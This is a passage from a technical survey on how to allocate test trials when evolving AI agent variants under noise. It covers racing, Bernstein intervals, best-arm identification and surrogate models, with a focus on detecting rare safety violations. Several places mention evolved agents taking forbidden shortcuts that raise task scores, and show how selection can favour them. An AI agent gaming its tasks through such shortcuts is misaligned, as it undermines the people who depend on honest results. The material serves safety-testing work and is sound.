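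Antipov and colleagues prove that a modest population can be enough to cope with noise. Their algorithm keeps one parent and makes a batch of children each generation, and noise may flip any of a string's n bits before scoring. If the batch size is at least a constant times ln n, the algorithm solves OneMax in the same order of time as without noise, even when a constant fraction of evaluations are wrong. With one child per generation, it can tolerate only about one wrong evaluation every n/log n generations.

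A large batch also helps preserve the parent's progress. A child is an exact copy of its parent about 37% of the time, so the chance that none of 20 children is an exact copy is about 0.01%. This explains why the result also holds when the algorithm always discards the parent. The version that keeps the parent re-scores it every generation as a precaution, but Antipov and Doerr later found re-scoring harmful on LeadingOnes.

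Recombination can average out noise over a much longer period. *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2018) studies the *compact genetic algorithm*, which stores the probability of a 1 at each position instead of storing variants. Each probability starts at one half. In each step, the algorithm draws two strings from these probabilities and scores each once. Wherever the strings differ, it moves the probability by 1/K towards the bit in the higher-scoring string. K plays the role of population size. With a large K, one wrong comparison has little effect, and the correct comparisons outweigh the wrong ones over many steps.

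On OneMax with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the compact algorithm very probably finds the best string in polynomial time if K grows faster than σ²√n log n. An elitist search that uses only mutation very probably fails to do so once σ² reaches n³, with any polynomial population size. In experiments on 100 bits, the compact algorithm was about ten times faster than a hill-climber with resampling.

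The proof relies on OneMax, where a 1 at any position always adds one point. In an agent, an edit to a prompt may help with one tool and hurt with another, so a separate probability for each edit can be misleading. The designer also needs to know the noise variance to choose K. Friedrich and colleagues avoid this requirement by running the algorithm repeatedly, doubling their guess of the variance each time, which takes more computation.

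When violations are rare, comparing two variants on one trial each seldom shows which is safer. If one variant violates in 1% of trials and the other in 0.1%, both are clean 98.9% of the time, and the algorithm chooses between them at random. When exactly one of them violates, it is the 1% variant about 91% of the time.

Pooling helps more when the testers already suspect a particular component. Suppose in the running example that all 100 of the 1% variants contain the same shortcut and the other 100 do not. Testers can learn little about any one variant from 20 trials, but they should see about 20 violations in the 2,000 trials with the shortcut and about 2 in the 2,000 without it. That difference is clear enough to justify removing the shortcut. The comparison fails if the violations have many separate causes, and testers who compare hundreds of components will find some large differences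 by luck.

### Running two variants on the same cases

Another way to reduce noise without extra trials is to give two variants the same test cases. Let a and b be the amounts by which their results on a case differ from their own averages. Then

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging over cases turns the three terms on the right into two variances and a covariance:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

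The covariance between two variants' results is zero when their cases are chosen separately, but positive when they share cases and both tend to do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones. If both variants' results have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the difference in their averages over n cases is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. If both variants pass half of their cases and ρ is 0.5, sharing cases lowers the standard error of that difference over 20 cases from 15.8 to 11.2 percentage points. Separate cases would need twice as many trials to match that.

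For rare violations the saving is much smaller. Take variants with rates of 1% and 0.1%, and suppose that every case on which the safer one fails also defeats the other. This is the largest possible overlap:

covariance = 0.001 − 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00099

The two variances add up to 0.0109, and subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.0089. The number of trials needed to tell the variants apart therefore falls by 18% at best, from about 1,060 each to about 865.

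A short test usually produces no failures to compare. With this overlap, neither variant fails on any of 20 shared cases 82% of the time, compared with 80% for separate cases. When neither fails, all 20 differences are zero, as they would be for two perfectly safe variants. Shared cases also leave the same situations untested for both variants, so if no case has a full disk, the comparison can't show which variant handles a full disk better.

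Pairing is more useful on scenarios already known to trigger violations. If a parent commits a violation in half of its runs on one scenario, ten clean runs by its child on that scenario are strong evidence that the mutation changed the behaviour there, but not evidence about the child's overall violation rate.

### Changing the number of repeats during the run

Early in a search, the variants often differ widely, so a few trials of each are enough to rank them. The differences shrink later, so many methods gradually increase the number of trials per variant. Qian and colleagues construct a problem that can be solved efficiently by adapting the number of trials per variant, but not by keeping that number fixed or by using a larger population.

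Much of the practical work concerns CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which searches over lists of numbers, such as the settings of a robot's gait. In each generation it draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones, and adjusts its spread and shape. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, noise does harm only when it changes the order of the candidates.

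*CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (Uchida, Nishihara and Shirakawa, 2024) describes *uncertainty handling*, which tests how much noise changes the ranking of candidates. The algorithm scores a random subset of the candidates a second time and measures how far they move in the ranking. If they move more than a set limit, it multiplies the number of repeats by a constant factor. Otherwise, it divides the number by the same factor.

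This rule fails on violation counts because most candidates tie at zero. If tied candidates share a rank, the ranking looks stable and the algorithm cuts the number of repeats. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, the ranking looks unstable and the number of repeats keeps rising, even when every candidate is perfectly safe.

A newer method, AR-CMA-ES, calculates the number of repeats directly. Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, derive a lower bound on the expected improvement in one generation. With M repeats it has the form c₁ − c₂/M, where c₂ is proportional to the noise variance. Dividing by M gives the improvement per repeat, which is greatest at

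M = 2c₂ / c₁

At that point the noise term cancels half of the improvement the bound would give without noise. Further repeats would recover some of that loss, but with less gain per repeat.

Dinu and colleagues compared their method with four others on ten artificial functions. With 20 dimensions and ten million evaluations, it came within 0.00004 of the best value in about 27% of runs. The next best method did so in 14%, and uncertainty handling in 9%. Their method assumes normally distributed noise of constant size, and they have not yet tested it on real problems. The evaluation budget was 2,500 times that of the running example.

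Two of the rival methods keep single evaluations and adapt the population size or the *learning rate*, which controls how far the cloud moves. Uchida and colleagues prove that single evaluations can lead the search to the wrong target when the noise grows with the score, whereas ranking by true averages cannot. Rare violations can cause a similar error, as when a shortcut's small gain in ordinary scores outweighed its violations under truncation selection. Even if a single violation cancels that gain, a variant with a 1% violation rate wins most comparisons until each comparison uses about 69 trials.

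Some searches can keep the number of repeats fixed. Cauwet (2014) proves in *Noisy Optimization* that a large enough fixed number is sufficient for certain evolution strategies if the noise fades quickly near the optimum. In a test with 50 runs, the median result was best with 12 repeats and the mean with 20. A few runs went badly wrong even with 16 repeats, and these failures matter more than the median result if any run might produce the deployed agent.

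Cauwet's condition is that the variance shrinks faster than the square of the expected score, where zero is the best score. A violation rate p doesn't meet this condition, because its variance is about p when p is small. The theorem doesn't prove that a fixed number of trials per variant must fail in that case, but the standard error formula shows that the number needed grows as the rate falls. Keeping the error at 30% of the rate takes about 11/p trials, which is 1,100 trials at a rate of 1% and 11,000 at 0.1%. Measuring a single variant with a 0.1% rate this precisely would therefore take more than the search's entire budget of 4,000 trials.

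## Racing and adaptive allocation of trials

When every variant gets the same number of trials, many of those trials go to variants that are already clearly worse than the rest. *Racing* tests the variants side by side and drops the clearly worse ones along the way, which leaves more trials for comparing variants with similar scores. It can save a large part of the trial budget when the score is task performance, but much less when the score is a count of rare violations, because most variants have the same count until very late in testing.

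### How a race works

Maron and Moore, in *Hoeffding Races*, used the method to choose among machine-learning models. Applied to variants, it works like this:

1. Pick a test case at random.
2. Run every surviving variant on it and update each variant's average score.
3. Calculate a confidence interval around each average, a range that very probably contains the true average.
4. Drop every variant whose best plausible score is worse than the leader's worst plausible score.
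5. Return to step 1 until one variant is left or the test cases run out.

Suppose that after 400 cases one agent has passed 65% and another 42%, and each interval extends about 7 points either way. The first agent's true pass rate is then at least 58% and the second's at most 49%, so the second drops out.

Maron and Moore tried racing on six prediction problems. In the best case, a robot-control problem, testing all 95 models on all 972 data points would have taken 92,340 evaluations. The race took 15,637 and left six models. On a problem about pool shots, racing saved only about a tenth of the evaluations and left 75 of the 95 models. The survivors always included the model that full testing would have chosen. Racing saves the fewest evaluations when the candidates are about equally good, as the children of one parent often are.

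An evolutionary search usually needs several parents, so Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, changed the race to find the best few variants of a generation rather than a single winner. Their version also accepts a variant early, without further trials, once its lower bound is above the upper bounds of enough rivals to secure it a place. They report that adding the race to CMA-ES made learning faster and more reliable.

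Their race also has a limit on the number of rounds. If a race ends undecided, the limit rises for the next generation, up to a maximum, and if a race ends early, the limit falls. When violations are rare, nearly every race would end undecided, so the limit would climb to its maximum even if all the variants were perfectly safe.

### Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals

The width of the intervals determines how soon a race can drop anyone. Let R be the range of possible scores, n the number of trials, s the measured standard deviation, and δ the accepted chance that an interval misses the true average. The two usual choices extend this far on each side of the measured average:

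Hoeffding: R × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Bernstein: s × √(2 ln(3/δ) / n) + 3R × ln(3/δ) / n

The Hoeffding interval uses only the range of the scores, so it must allow for the largest spread that range permits, while the Bernstein interval uses the measured spread, s. When s is small, the first term of the Bernstein interval is close to zero, and the second shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. The table gives both intervals for outcomes of 0 or 1 and δ = 5%.

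| Trials | Hoeffding | Bernstein, half the trials pass | Bernstein, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points | 93 points | 61 points |
| 100 | 13.6 points | 26.6 points | 12.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 5.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.12 points |

The Bernstein interval is never narrower than the Hoeffding interval when the pass rate is near 50%. For a variant with no recorded unsafe behaviour, the Bernstein interval becomes narrower after about 80 trials and is eleven times narrower after 10,000. If measured rates match the true ones, the intervals for variants with unsafe rates of 1% and 0.1% stop overlapping after about 91,000 trials each with Hoeffding and about 5,900 each with Bernstein. Both methods need many more trials than the roughly 1,060 for a single comparison of fixed size, partly because their intervals hold for any distribution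 of scores within the range.

*Handling Expensive Optimization with Large Noise* (Coulom, Rolet and colleagues, 2010) gives the general rule for Bernstein races. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the length of a race grows at most as 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between the best and worst true averages. If the gap is comparable to the largest average, the length grows only as 1/gap. Violation rates of 1% and 0.1% meet this condition, as do 0.1% and 0.01%, so telling the second pair apart would take about ten times as many trials as the first, rather than a hundred times as many.

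A race between two equally good designs may go on almost indefinitely, and its result is meaningless. Coulom and colleagues avoid this by racing three evenly spaced points on a line through the space of designs. The three can't all be equally far from the best design, so at least two must differ in quality. This works for numerical settings with a single best point, but not for prompts and tools, which don't lie on a line.

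A race also calculates a great many intervals, and one bad interval can eliminate the best variant. With m variants and n rounds, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most δ × n × m. To keep the overall chance at Δ, Maron and Moore therefore set

δ = Δ / (n × m)

In the running example, 200 variants and 20 rounds make 4,000 intervals. For an overall error of 5%, each Hoeffding interval after 20 trials extends 55 percentage points either side of the measured rate. Two intervals can separate only if the measured rates differ by 109 points, which is impossible, so this race could never drop a variant, even one that misbehaved in all 20 trials.

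Maron and Moore call their correction "extremely pessimistic". Comparing variants less often makes it less so. In *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel propose re-testing in growing batches instead of once per round. With 200 variants and 1,000 trials each, making ten comparisons instead of a thousand would narrow the Hoeffding intervals by about 16%, but they would still be far too wide to distinguish rates of 1% and 0.1%.

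### Successive halving and irace

*Successive halving* does without confidence intervals. It tests every variant a few times, drops the worse half, tests the rest again and repeats until one is left. The number of survivors at each stage is fixed in advance, so the total cost is too. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, divide a budget of k trials among n variants by giving each survivor k/(2n) trials per round:

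k/2 + k/4 + k/8 + … ≈ k

Each round tests half as many variants as the one before and so uses half as many evaluations. In simulations with 8,192 evaluations and up to 4,096 variants, testing every variant equally did poorly even with moderate noise, and halving did significantly better. The simulated noise was bell-shaped, so every trial helped to rank the variants.

Eliminating variants in rounds works less well with violation counts. In the running example, each survivor gets 10 trials per round, and the field shrinks from 200 to 100, 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1. The first round uses 2,000 trials, half the budget. Only about 11 variants have a violation in that round, so the tie-breaking rule picks the other 89 or so that drop out. The winner will usually have 70 clean trials and about a 35% chance of being a 1% variant. That is better than the 45% chance from testing all 200 variants equally,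 but picking 10 variants at random and testing each 400 times leaves only about a 3% chance for the same 4,000 trials. When early rounds can't separate good variants from bad, it is better to discard most variants untested and use the trials on the rest.

*irace*, which Luo and colleagues list among racing methods, is a program for tuning the settings of other algorithms. It draws a batch of settings at random, races them over a series of problems, draws the next batch close to the survivors, and repeats. This makes it a small evolutionary search with a race in each generation. Its standard elimination test, the Friedman test, ranks the candidates on each problem and compares their ranks instead of their raw scores, so that one problem with very large scores does not decide the race. When candidates are scored on rare violations, however, they usually all tie on a given case, and that case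 adds nothing to the comparison.

### Testing the most doubtful variants next

A search can also decide after every trial which variant to test next. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski propose a rule for this called candidate selection. It gives each variant a confidence value: the squared gap between the variant's average and its strongest rival's, multiplied by the variant's number of trials. The variant with the lowest value gets the next trial. In their simulations, the rule came close to a near-optimal procedure that knew the true spread of quality and noise.

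The rule fails when variants tie with clean records. The gap between them is then zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by the number of trials. A variant with 5 clean trials therefore gets the same confidence value as one with 500, and the rule does not prioritise further testing of the first.

*LUCIE* (Lecarpentier, Templier and colleagues, 2022) uses confidence intervals instead. It divides the population into provisional winners and losers. At each step it tests the winner with the lowest lower bound and the loser with the highest upper bound, since these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group. It stops when their intervals overlap by less than a tolerance ε, or when it reaches a cap on trials. It also keeps survivors' earlier results, so their intervals narrow from one generation to the next.

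When several variants have shown no violations, those with the fewest trials have the widest confidence intervals, so LUCIE tests them first. This counteracts the advantage that under-tested variants have in a ranking by raw violation rate. But it does not make each trial more informative, and a new variant may still need hundreds of trials.

Lecarpentier and colleagues compared LUCIE with a plain evolutionary search and with one that averaged ten evaluations per variant. On 10-bit OneMax and LeadingOnes problems, the plain search was fastest without noise, and LUCIE was best when the noise was one or two times the maximum score. In three simulated balancing and swinging tasks, LUCIE still found good controllers when the noise was up to eight times the largest achievable score.

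The method guarantees, with high probability, that no selected variant is more than ε worse than the weakest of the true winners. In the control tasks, ε was the whole range of scores in the previous generation, so the guarantee ruled out almost nothing. The benefit must have come from putting the repeat trials where they were most useful rather than from the guarantee.

### One violation against a long clean record

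In a safety race, a violation provides much more evidence than a clean trial. In the running example, a violation multiplies the odds that a variant has the 1% rate rather than the 0.1% rate by 10. A clean trial favours the 0.1% rate by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so it takes about 254 clean trials to cancel one violation.

One violation can therefore end a variant's race on the first trial, but no number of clean trials ends it unless the tester sets a limit. The strictest rule drops a variant at its first violation and keeps it if it completes a fixed number of trials without one. For 100 variants of each kind, it gives these results:

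| Trials per variant | 0.1% variants discarded | 1% variants kept | Share of 1% variants among survivors | Total trials used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 82% | 45% | 3,800 |
| 100 | 10% | 37% | 29% | 15,900 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.7% | 1% | 49,300 |

At 20 trials per variant, the rule discards few variants and saves only 5% of the trials. At 500, it removes nearly all the 1% variants, but also 39 of the 100 safer 0.1% variants. Dropping variants early then cuts the total from 100,000 trials to about 49,000. About 80% of those go to the 0.1% variants, because most of them survive to the end. A race on task scores saves trials by quickly dropping bad variants, but a safety race still uses most of its trials on the good ones.

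Losing safe variants may be acceptable if the search can easily produce more. If it can't, the tester can wait for a second violation before rejecting a variant. Over 500 trials, that rule keeps 91% of the variants with a 0.1% violation rate and 4% of those with a 1% rate, and uses about 68,000 trials in total. Sequential tests set such limits to guarantee a chosen error rate.

Strict rules also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of safe trials. The one-violation rule would then discard 67% of the 0.1% variants within 100 trials, instead of 10%. Having a person check each flagged trial before dropping the variant would prevent most of this damage and take little work, because flags are rare, but it would not catch violations that the judge misses.

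### Best-arm identification with rare outcomes

Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and wants to find the best one in as few plays as possible. Here each machine, or *arm*, is a variant and each play is a trial.

*Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) considers arms that almost always give no reward and very occasionally give a large one. Its main example is online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks on an advertisement and few of those buy anything. In its model, an arm gives a reward of a/γ^α with probability pγ^α, where γ is a small number and α sets how rare that arm's rewards are. The average reward is a × p, whatever the value of γ. An arm with frequent small rewards can therefore have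 the same average as one with rare large rewards, so the frequency of rewards alone isn't enough to identify the best arm.

Existing methods for this problem, called track-and-stop, work in rounds:

1. Estimate each arm's distribution of rewards from the trials so far.
2. Calculate how to divide the next trials so as to settle the question soonest if those estimates were exact.
3. Run the trials in those proportions, with a minimum number for every arm.
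4. Stop when the evidence that the leader is best passes a threshold, and otherwise return to step 1.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation, and the method repeats it many times. Bhattacharjee and colleagues simplify it with the Poisson approximation. When an event has a small probability p, the number of events in n trials approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean np. For 20 trials with a 1% chance each, the approximation gives a probability of no events of e^(−0.2), or 81.9%, and the exact figure is 81.8%.

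The approximation also simplifies the measure of evidence. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a variant has violation rate p or q, and its true rate is p. On a logarithmic scale, the average evidence per trial is

exact: p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Poisson: p ln(p/q) + q − p

With p = 1% and q = 0.1%, the two formulas give 0.01407 and 0.01403. With that much evidence per trial, about 210 trials of a 1% variant produce average evidence of 20 to 1 against the lower rate. With p and q swapped, a 0.1% variant needs about 450 trials to produce equally strong evidence for the lower rate. Clearing a safe variant therefore takes about twice as many trials as exposing an unsafe one, even for a tester who knows that only these two rates are possible.

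In a test with three arms whose rewards came about once in a thousand trials, the simplified method cut the average computing time from 620 seconds to 52 but raised the number of samples from 0.93 million to 0.98 million. Across all four experiments, it was about 6 to 15 times faster and used 2% to 13% more samples. That tradeoff suits an advertiser with millions of viewers, but not someone testing agents at $6 a trial. They would pay nearly $6 million for the test, including about $300,000 for 50,000 extra trials that save less than ten minutes of computing.

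The tester also needs to know an upper limit on each arm's reward. Without one, an arm could have an enormous reward so rare that nobody has seen it, and no finite number of trials could rule out that this arm is best. If every violation counts as 1, the limit is 1. If violations differ in severity, the tester has to state the worst harm that a variant could do. An agent that has only deleted temporary files so far might later delete a customer database, and the tester can learn little from its test record about how bad that would be.

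The model is also hard to apply here because its objective is to find the arm with the highest average reward. In a safety test the objective is the lowest average harm, so the safest variant produces the fewest informative trials. The model also assumes a single best arm, but in the running example 100 variants share the lowest violation rate, and a method that has to find the best one would keep comparing equally safe variants. Accepting any variant below a chosen violation rate would be more sensible.

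The analysis does confirm that the total number of trials is proportional to 1/γ^α for the rarest arm, since the method can't stop until the arms have had enough trials to produce at least a few events. Events that are ten times rarer therefore require ten times as many trials, as in Coulom and colleagues' rule.

### How current agent searches allocate trials

Recent agent searches use a simpler version of these ideas, giving new variants small tests and reserving larger ones for variants that look promising. DarwinX does this with the three-run screening and five-run confirmation described earlier. It also re-tests a child on tasks its ancestors could solve before the child can become a parent. Zhang and colleagues made the screening lenient because a strict early test could stop the search before useful variants appear.

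The search uses the same division to choose parents. With a set probability, it breeds from the confirmed variant with the largest total gain over its line of descent, and otherwise it draws from the wider population. In the browser experiment, the search accepted 26 changes and reverted 36. The success rate on new tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, with runs that took a forbidden shortcut counted as failures.

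Repeated runs did not prevent overfitting to the tasks used for selection. On TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks, the score on the training subset rose from 50.5% to 100%. But on 41 held-out tasks, the starting agent solved 25 and the evolved agent solved 28, a difference that could easily be chance.

The confirmation stage could do more for safety if all its trials were checked for violations. It runs each of 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials. Checking them all would give about a 99% chance of catching a variant with a 1% violation rate, and about a 36% chance of catching one with a 0.1% rate. The search already runs these trials, so only the checking would be extra work. The real chances would be lower, because the five runs of a task resemble one another and ordinary tasks may never trigger the dangerous behaviour. DarwinX audited for forbidden shortcuts only after the search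 had finished.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves an agent's own source code, also tests variants in stages. Zhang and colleagues describe testing a variant on more tasks as confidence in it grows. A related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, ranks variants by a low percentile of their plausible pass rates. This penalises under-tested variants, as does ranking by the upper bound on the violation rate.

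Staged testing can backfire if task performance determines which variants reach the safety test. Suppose again that the 1% variants all take a shortcut that raises their task scores by one standard deviation. If the 20 variants with the highest task scores out of 200 each get 200 safety trials, about 17 of the 20 will have the shortcut. Among those that show no unsafe behaviour in those trials, about 52% will be 1% variants. The share would have been 14% if the 20 had been chosen at random.

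EvalAlloc, the method of Luo and colleagues, plans the whole budget in advance. For a search with 80 variants and 300 test items, it works as follows:

1. Run the first 10 variants on all 300 items.
2. Use the results to find the 54 most informative items, and fit a statistical model that predicts a variant's results on items it has not tried.
3. Run each later variant on those 54 items and 6 others, and let the model estimate its full score.
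4. After the search, put all the variants through four rounds of halving on 30, 60, 120 and 300 items, which leave 30, 15, 8 and finally 1.

The final rounds reuse earlier results and run only the missing items. All variants share a core set of items, which, like pairing, makes comparisons less noisy. In replays of completed searches, variants with full scores within 3 points of each other were ranked correctly 73% of the time with shared informative items and 65% with shared random items.

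Luo and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with two evolution programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, and ran each combination three times. They measured the number of trials used as a share of the number needed to run every proposed variant on every item.

| Method | ShinkaEvolve: average score | Cost | AdaEvolve: average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing during search, halving at the end | 67.8% | 22% | 64.0% | 23% |
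| Random half of the items | 69.1% | 42% | 68.9% | 49% |
| All items | 69.7% | 84% | 70.9% | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 44% | 72.3% | 46% |

EvalAlloc did at least as well as full testing while using about half as many trials. Its lead of little more than a point is weak evidence that it is better, because on some benchmarks the scores of its three runs had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. Replacing the informative items with random ones lowered the average score by 2.9 points, and leaving out the final halving lowered it by 1.7. The saving in money may be smaller than the saving in trials. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many trials as full testing but 65% as much text, since informative items and strong variants tend to need longer runs.

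The preference for informative items also makes EvalAlloc unsuitable for rare harm. A safety case that triggers a violation in 1% of runs will show no violation in the first ten variants about 90% of the time. It then looks like an item that every variant passes, so the search leaves it out of the core. Most later variants will not run that case during the search, and only the last eight are certain to run it, once each.

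DarwinX and EvalAlloc both measure task success, so their results don't show how well they would find rare violations. But the trials that EvalAlloc saves could be used for a separate safety test. Compared with full testing, it saved roughly 10,000 to 13,000 trials per search, or 1,200 to 1,600 for each of the eight finalists. That is enough to distinguish a variant with a 1% violation rate from one with a 0.1% rate, provided that the test cases can trigger the violations and at least one finalist is safe.

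## Surrogate models in place of trials

EvalAlloc saves trials partly by estimating a variant's results on test items it has not run. A *surrogate model* goes further and predicts the score of a variant that has not run at all. The search can then screen thousands of variants cheaply and spend its trials on a few of them:

1. Test a first batch of variants.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
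3. Generate new variants and predict each one's score, with an uncertainty.
4. Use the predictions and uncertainties to choose which variants to test.
5. Run those trials, add the results to the data and return to step 2.

In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) compared three versions of this loop. Pre-selection tests a child only if the surrogate predicts that it beats its parent. The individual-based version ranks parents and children together and tests those with the best predictions. The generation-based version breeds for 30 generations on predictions alone, then tests the single best variant. To control accuracy, they used a stand-in surrogate that reversed the true comparison between two variants with a chosen probability. Generation-based search did best over a broad range of accuracies, while individual-based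 search did best at low accuracy and pre-selection did best at high accuracy.

These results probably overstate how well the generation-based version would work with a real surrogate, because the stand-in's errors were random. A real surrogate repeats the same error about the same variant, and 30 generations without a trial give the search plenty of time to find such errors.

### Predicting from similar variants

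The most common surrogate for expensive tests is the *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar variants have similar true scores. The designer chooses a formula for the similarity ρ, which is 1 for identical variants and falls towards 0 as they differ. Let μ be the average true score, s² the variance of the true scores and e² the noise variance of a measured score y. After testing one variant, the prediction for another is:

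prediction = μ + ρ × s² / (s² + e²) × (y − μ)

uncertainty² = s² × (1 − ρ² × s² / (s² + e²))

The fraction is the shrinkage factor from earlier, and multiplying by ρ shrinks the prediction further. With many tested variants, the formulas become:

prediction = μ + k (K + N)⁻¹ (y − μ)

uncertainty² = s² − k (K + N)⁻¹ kᵀ

Here y is the vector of measured scores, K is the matrix of covariances between the tested variants, k is the vector of the new variant's covariances with them, and N is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. Without N, the predictions would reproduce every lucky score exactly.

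For example, suppose true pass rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one variant has passed 14 of its 20 trials.

| Similarity to the tested variant | Predicted pass rate | Uncertainty | Prediction + 2 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same variant) | 58.9% | 7.5 points | 73.8% |
| 0.8 | 57.1% | 8.5 points | 74.0% |
| 0.1 | 50.9% | 10.0 points | 70.8% |

The prediction for a new variant is more uncertain when the variant is less similar to the tested ones, because their trials provide less information about it. At a similarity of zero, the prediction is the average and the uncertainty is the full 10 points.

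The last column applies the *upper confidence bound* rule, which tests the variant with the highest sum of prediction and a multiple of its uncertainty. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) includes it among the rules that AI agents can choose when they control such a search. Here the close relative scores highest, narrowly ahead of re-testing the variant itself. The rule allows for noise because it starts from the shrunken prediction of 58.9%, not the measured 70%.

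A popular alternative, *expected improvement*, calculates how much a new variant should beat the best score by, on average. *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (2017) gives a version that uses the best measured score, which may be high by luck. The close relative's expected improvement is only 0.2 points over a best score of 70%, compared with 2.6 points over 58.9%.

Both rules favour variants that might be good, which makes sense for choosing a test but not for choosing what to deploy.

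Agents also lack an obvious measure of similarity. *How to Guide LLM Generation* (2026) describes a further difficulty in searches where a language model writes the variants: the search picks a parent before the child's code exists. Its method therefore predicts a numerical summary of the likely child, then uses a second surrogate to estimate that child's value.

### Selection finds the model's errors

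The winner's curse applies to a surrogate model's predictions as well as to trials, so the variant with the best prediction is often overrated. A Gaussian process would avoid this if all its assumptions were correct, because shrinkage would make even its best prediction right on average, but real surrogates are only approximately right. Because predictions take little compute, a search can compare more variants, which makes the overestimate larger. Among equally good variants with independent prediction errors, the best of 200 predictions is too high by about 2.75 standard errors on average, and the best of 4,096 by about 3.6.

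*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied surrogate-assisted search on aircraft wings described by 38 numbers. The surrogate predicted a wing's ratio of lift to drag in about a second, while a full airflow simulation took about 30 processor-core hours. A simulation could also fail to return a score, often because the software could not build a valid grid around the wing. Each search had 4,096 predictions and 32 simulations. The table gives the share of simulations that returned a valid score.

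| Use of the simulation results | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: test the 32 best predictions | 0% | 26% | 37% |
| Choose among designs already stored | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Guide the generation of new designs | 4% | 77% | 77% |

The surrogate was trained only on successful simulations, so it could give a high prediction to a design that would fail. A surrogate fitted to an agent's task scores would likewise fail to detect violations. Choosing more carefully among the stored designs didn't help, because the search had already filled its store with designs that the surrogate overrated.

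Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the failures. On the original data, these ranked a failing design as riskier than a working one 65% to 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. On designs that the searches proposed, they did so 41% to 75% of the time. A different grid setting produced valid grids for 605 of 1,913 failed shapes, so a failure does not prove that the wing was bad.

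The surrogate was still useful. At medium lift, a search without a surrogate ended with an average lift-to-drag ratio of 17.0, compared with 33.0 for the search that used results to guide new designs. Part of that gap may come from 62 earlier simulation results that only the surrogate-assisted searches received.

Using several surrogates can make predictions more robust. *An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models* (Nishihara, Jin and Nakata, 2026) combines accurate models that differ in smoothness. Disagreement between models can flag a doubtful prediction, but models fitted only to records without unsafe behaviour will usually all predict that everything is safe.

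### Sixty clean records

Suppose a search has tested 60 variants 20 times each and seen no violations. A Gaussian process that estimates noise from the spread of each variant's own results will estimate zero noise and treat every variant's violation rate as exactly zero. A *binomial surrogate* avoids this mistake by using the numbers of violations and trials. It still predicts that every variant is safe, because nothing in the data distinguishes one variant from another.

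A surrogate model's estimate for an untested variant depends on the prior and on how closely related the model assumes the variants are. The table uses the two beta priors from earlier, with means of 50% and 0.1%.

| Assumed violation rate of the new variant | Estimate, uniform prior | Estimate, 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the tested variants | 50% | 0.1% |
| Same as one tested variant | 4.5% | 0.098% |
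| Same as all 60 tested variants | 0.083% | 0.045% |

The same 1,200 clean trials can give estimated violation rates anywhere from 0.045% to 50%. A Gaussian process normally uses differences between scores to estimate how fast similarity should fall with distance, but here all the scores are the same. If the program also fits the average violation rate, the best fit is zero for every variant, because only a zero rate gives 1,200 clean trials a probability of 1.

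The record does limit how common bad variants can be. If a share q of variants misbehaved in every trial, the probability that all 60 were clean would be (1 − q)⁶⁰, which is 5% when q is 4.9%. So nearly one new variant in 20 could be this unsafe, and more trials of the same 60 variants would not lower that figure. For variants that misbehave in only 1% of trials, the share could be as high as 27%, because 20 trials of such a variant usually show no misbehaviour.

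In practice, learned models can underestimate danger. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that in navigation tasks with sparse safety costs, the learned model underestimated those costs early in training, and the agents then exceeded their safety limits.

When all the predictions are equal, the upper confidence bound rule selects the variant whose prediction is most uncertain, usually the one least like those already tested. Testing that variant is a reasonable way to look for violations, and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a similar surrogate to search for failures directly.

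### When to pool related variants

Pooling trials across variants works well when the failure rate changes smoothly from one variant to the next. Coulom and colleagues tested a surrogate that fits one smooth surface to every pass-or-fail trial so far and samples where the surface is most uncertain. On an artificial problem with two settings, the failure rate was 50% at the best point and rose with the square of the distance from it. To get ten times closer to that minimum failure rate, the surrogate needed about 10 times as many trials, whereas the proven guarantee for racing requires about 100 times as many. Racing did better when the failure rate rose linearly from zero, which did not match the surrogate's assumed shape. Failures were also common in the first problem, so every trial was informative.

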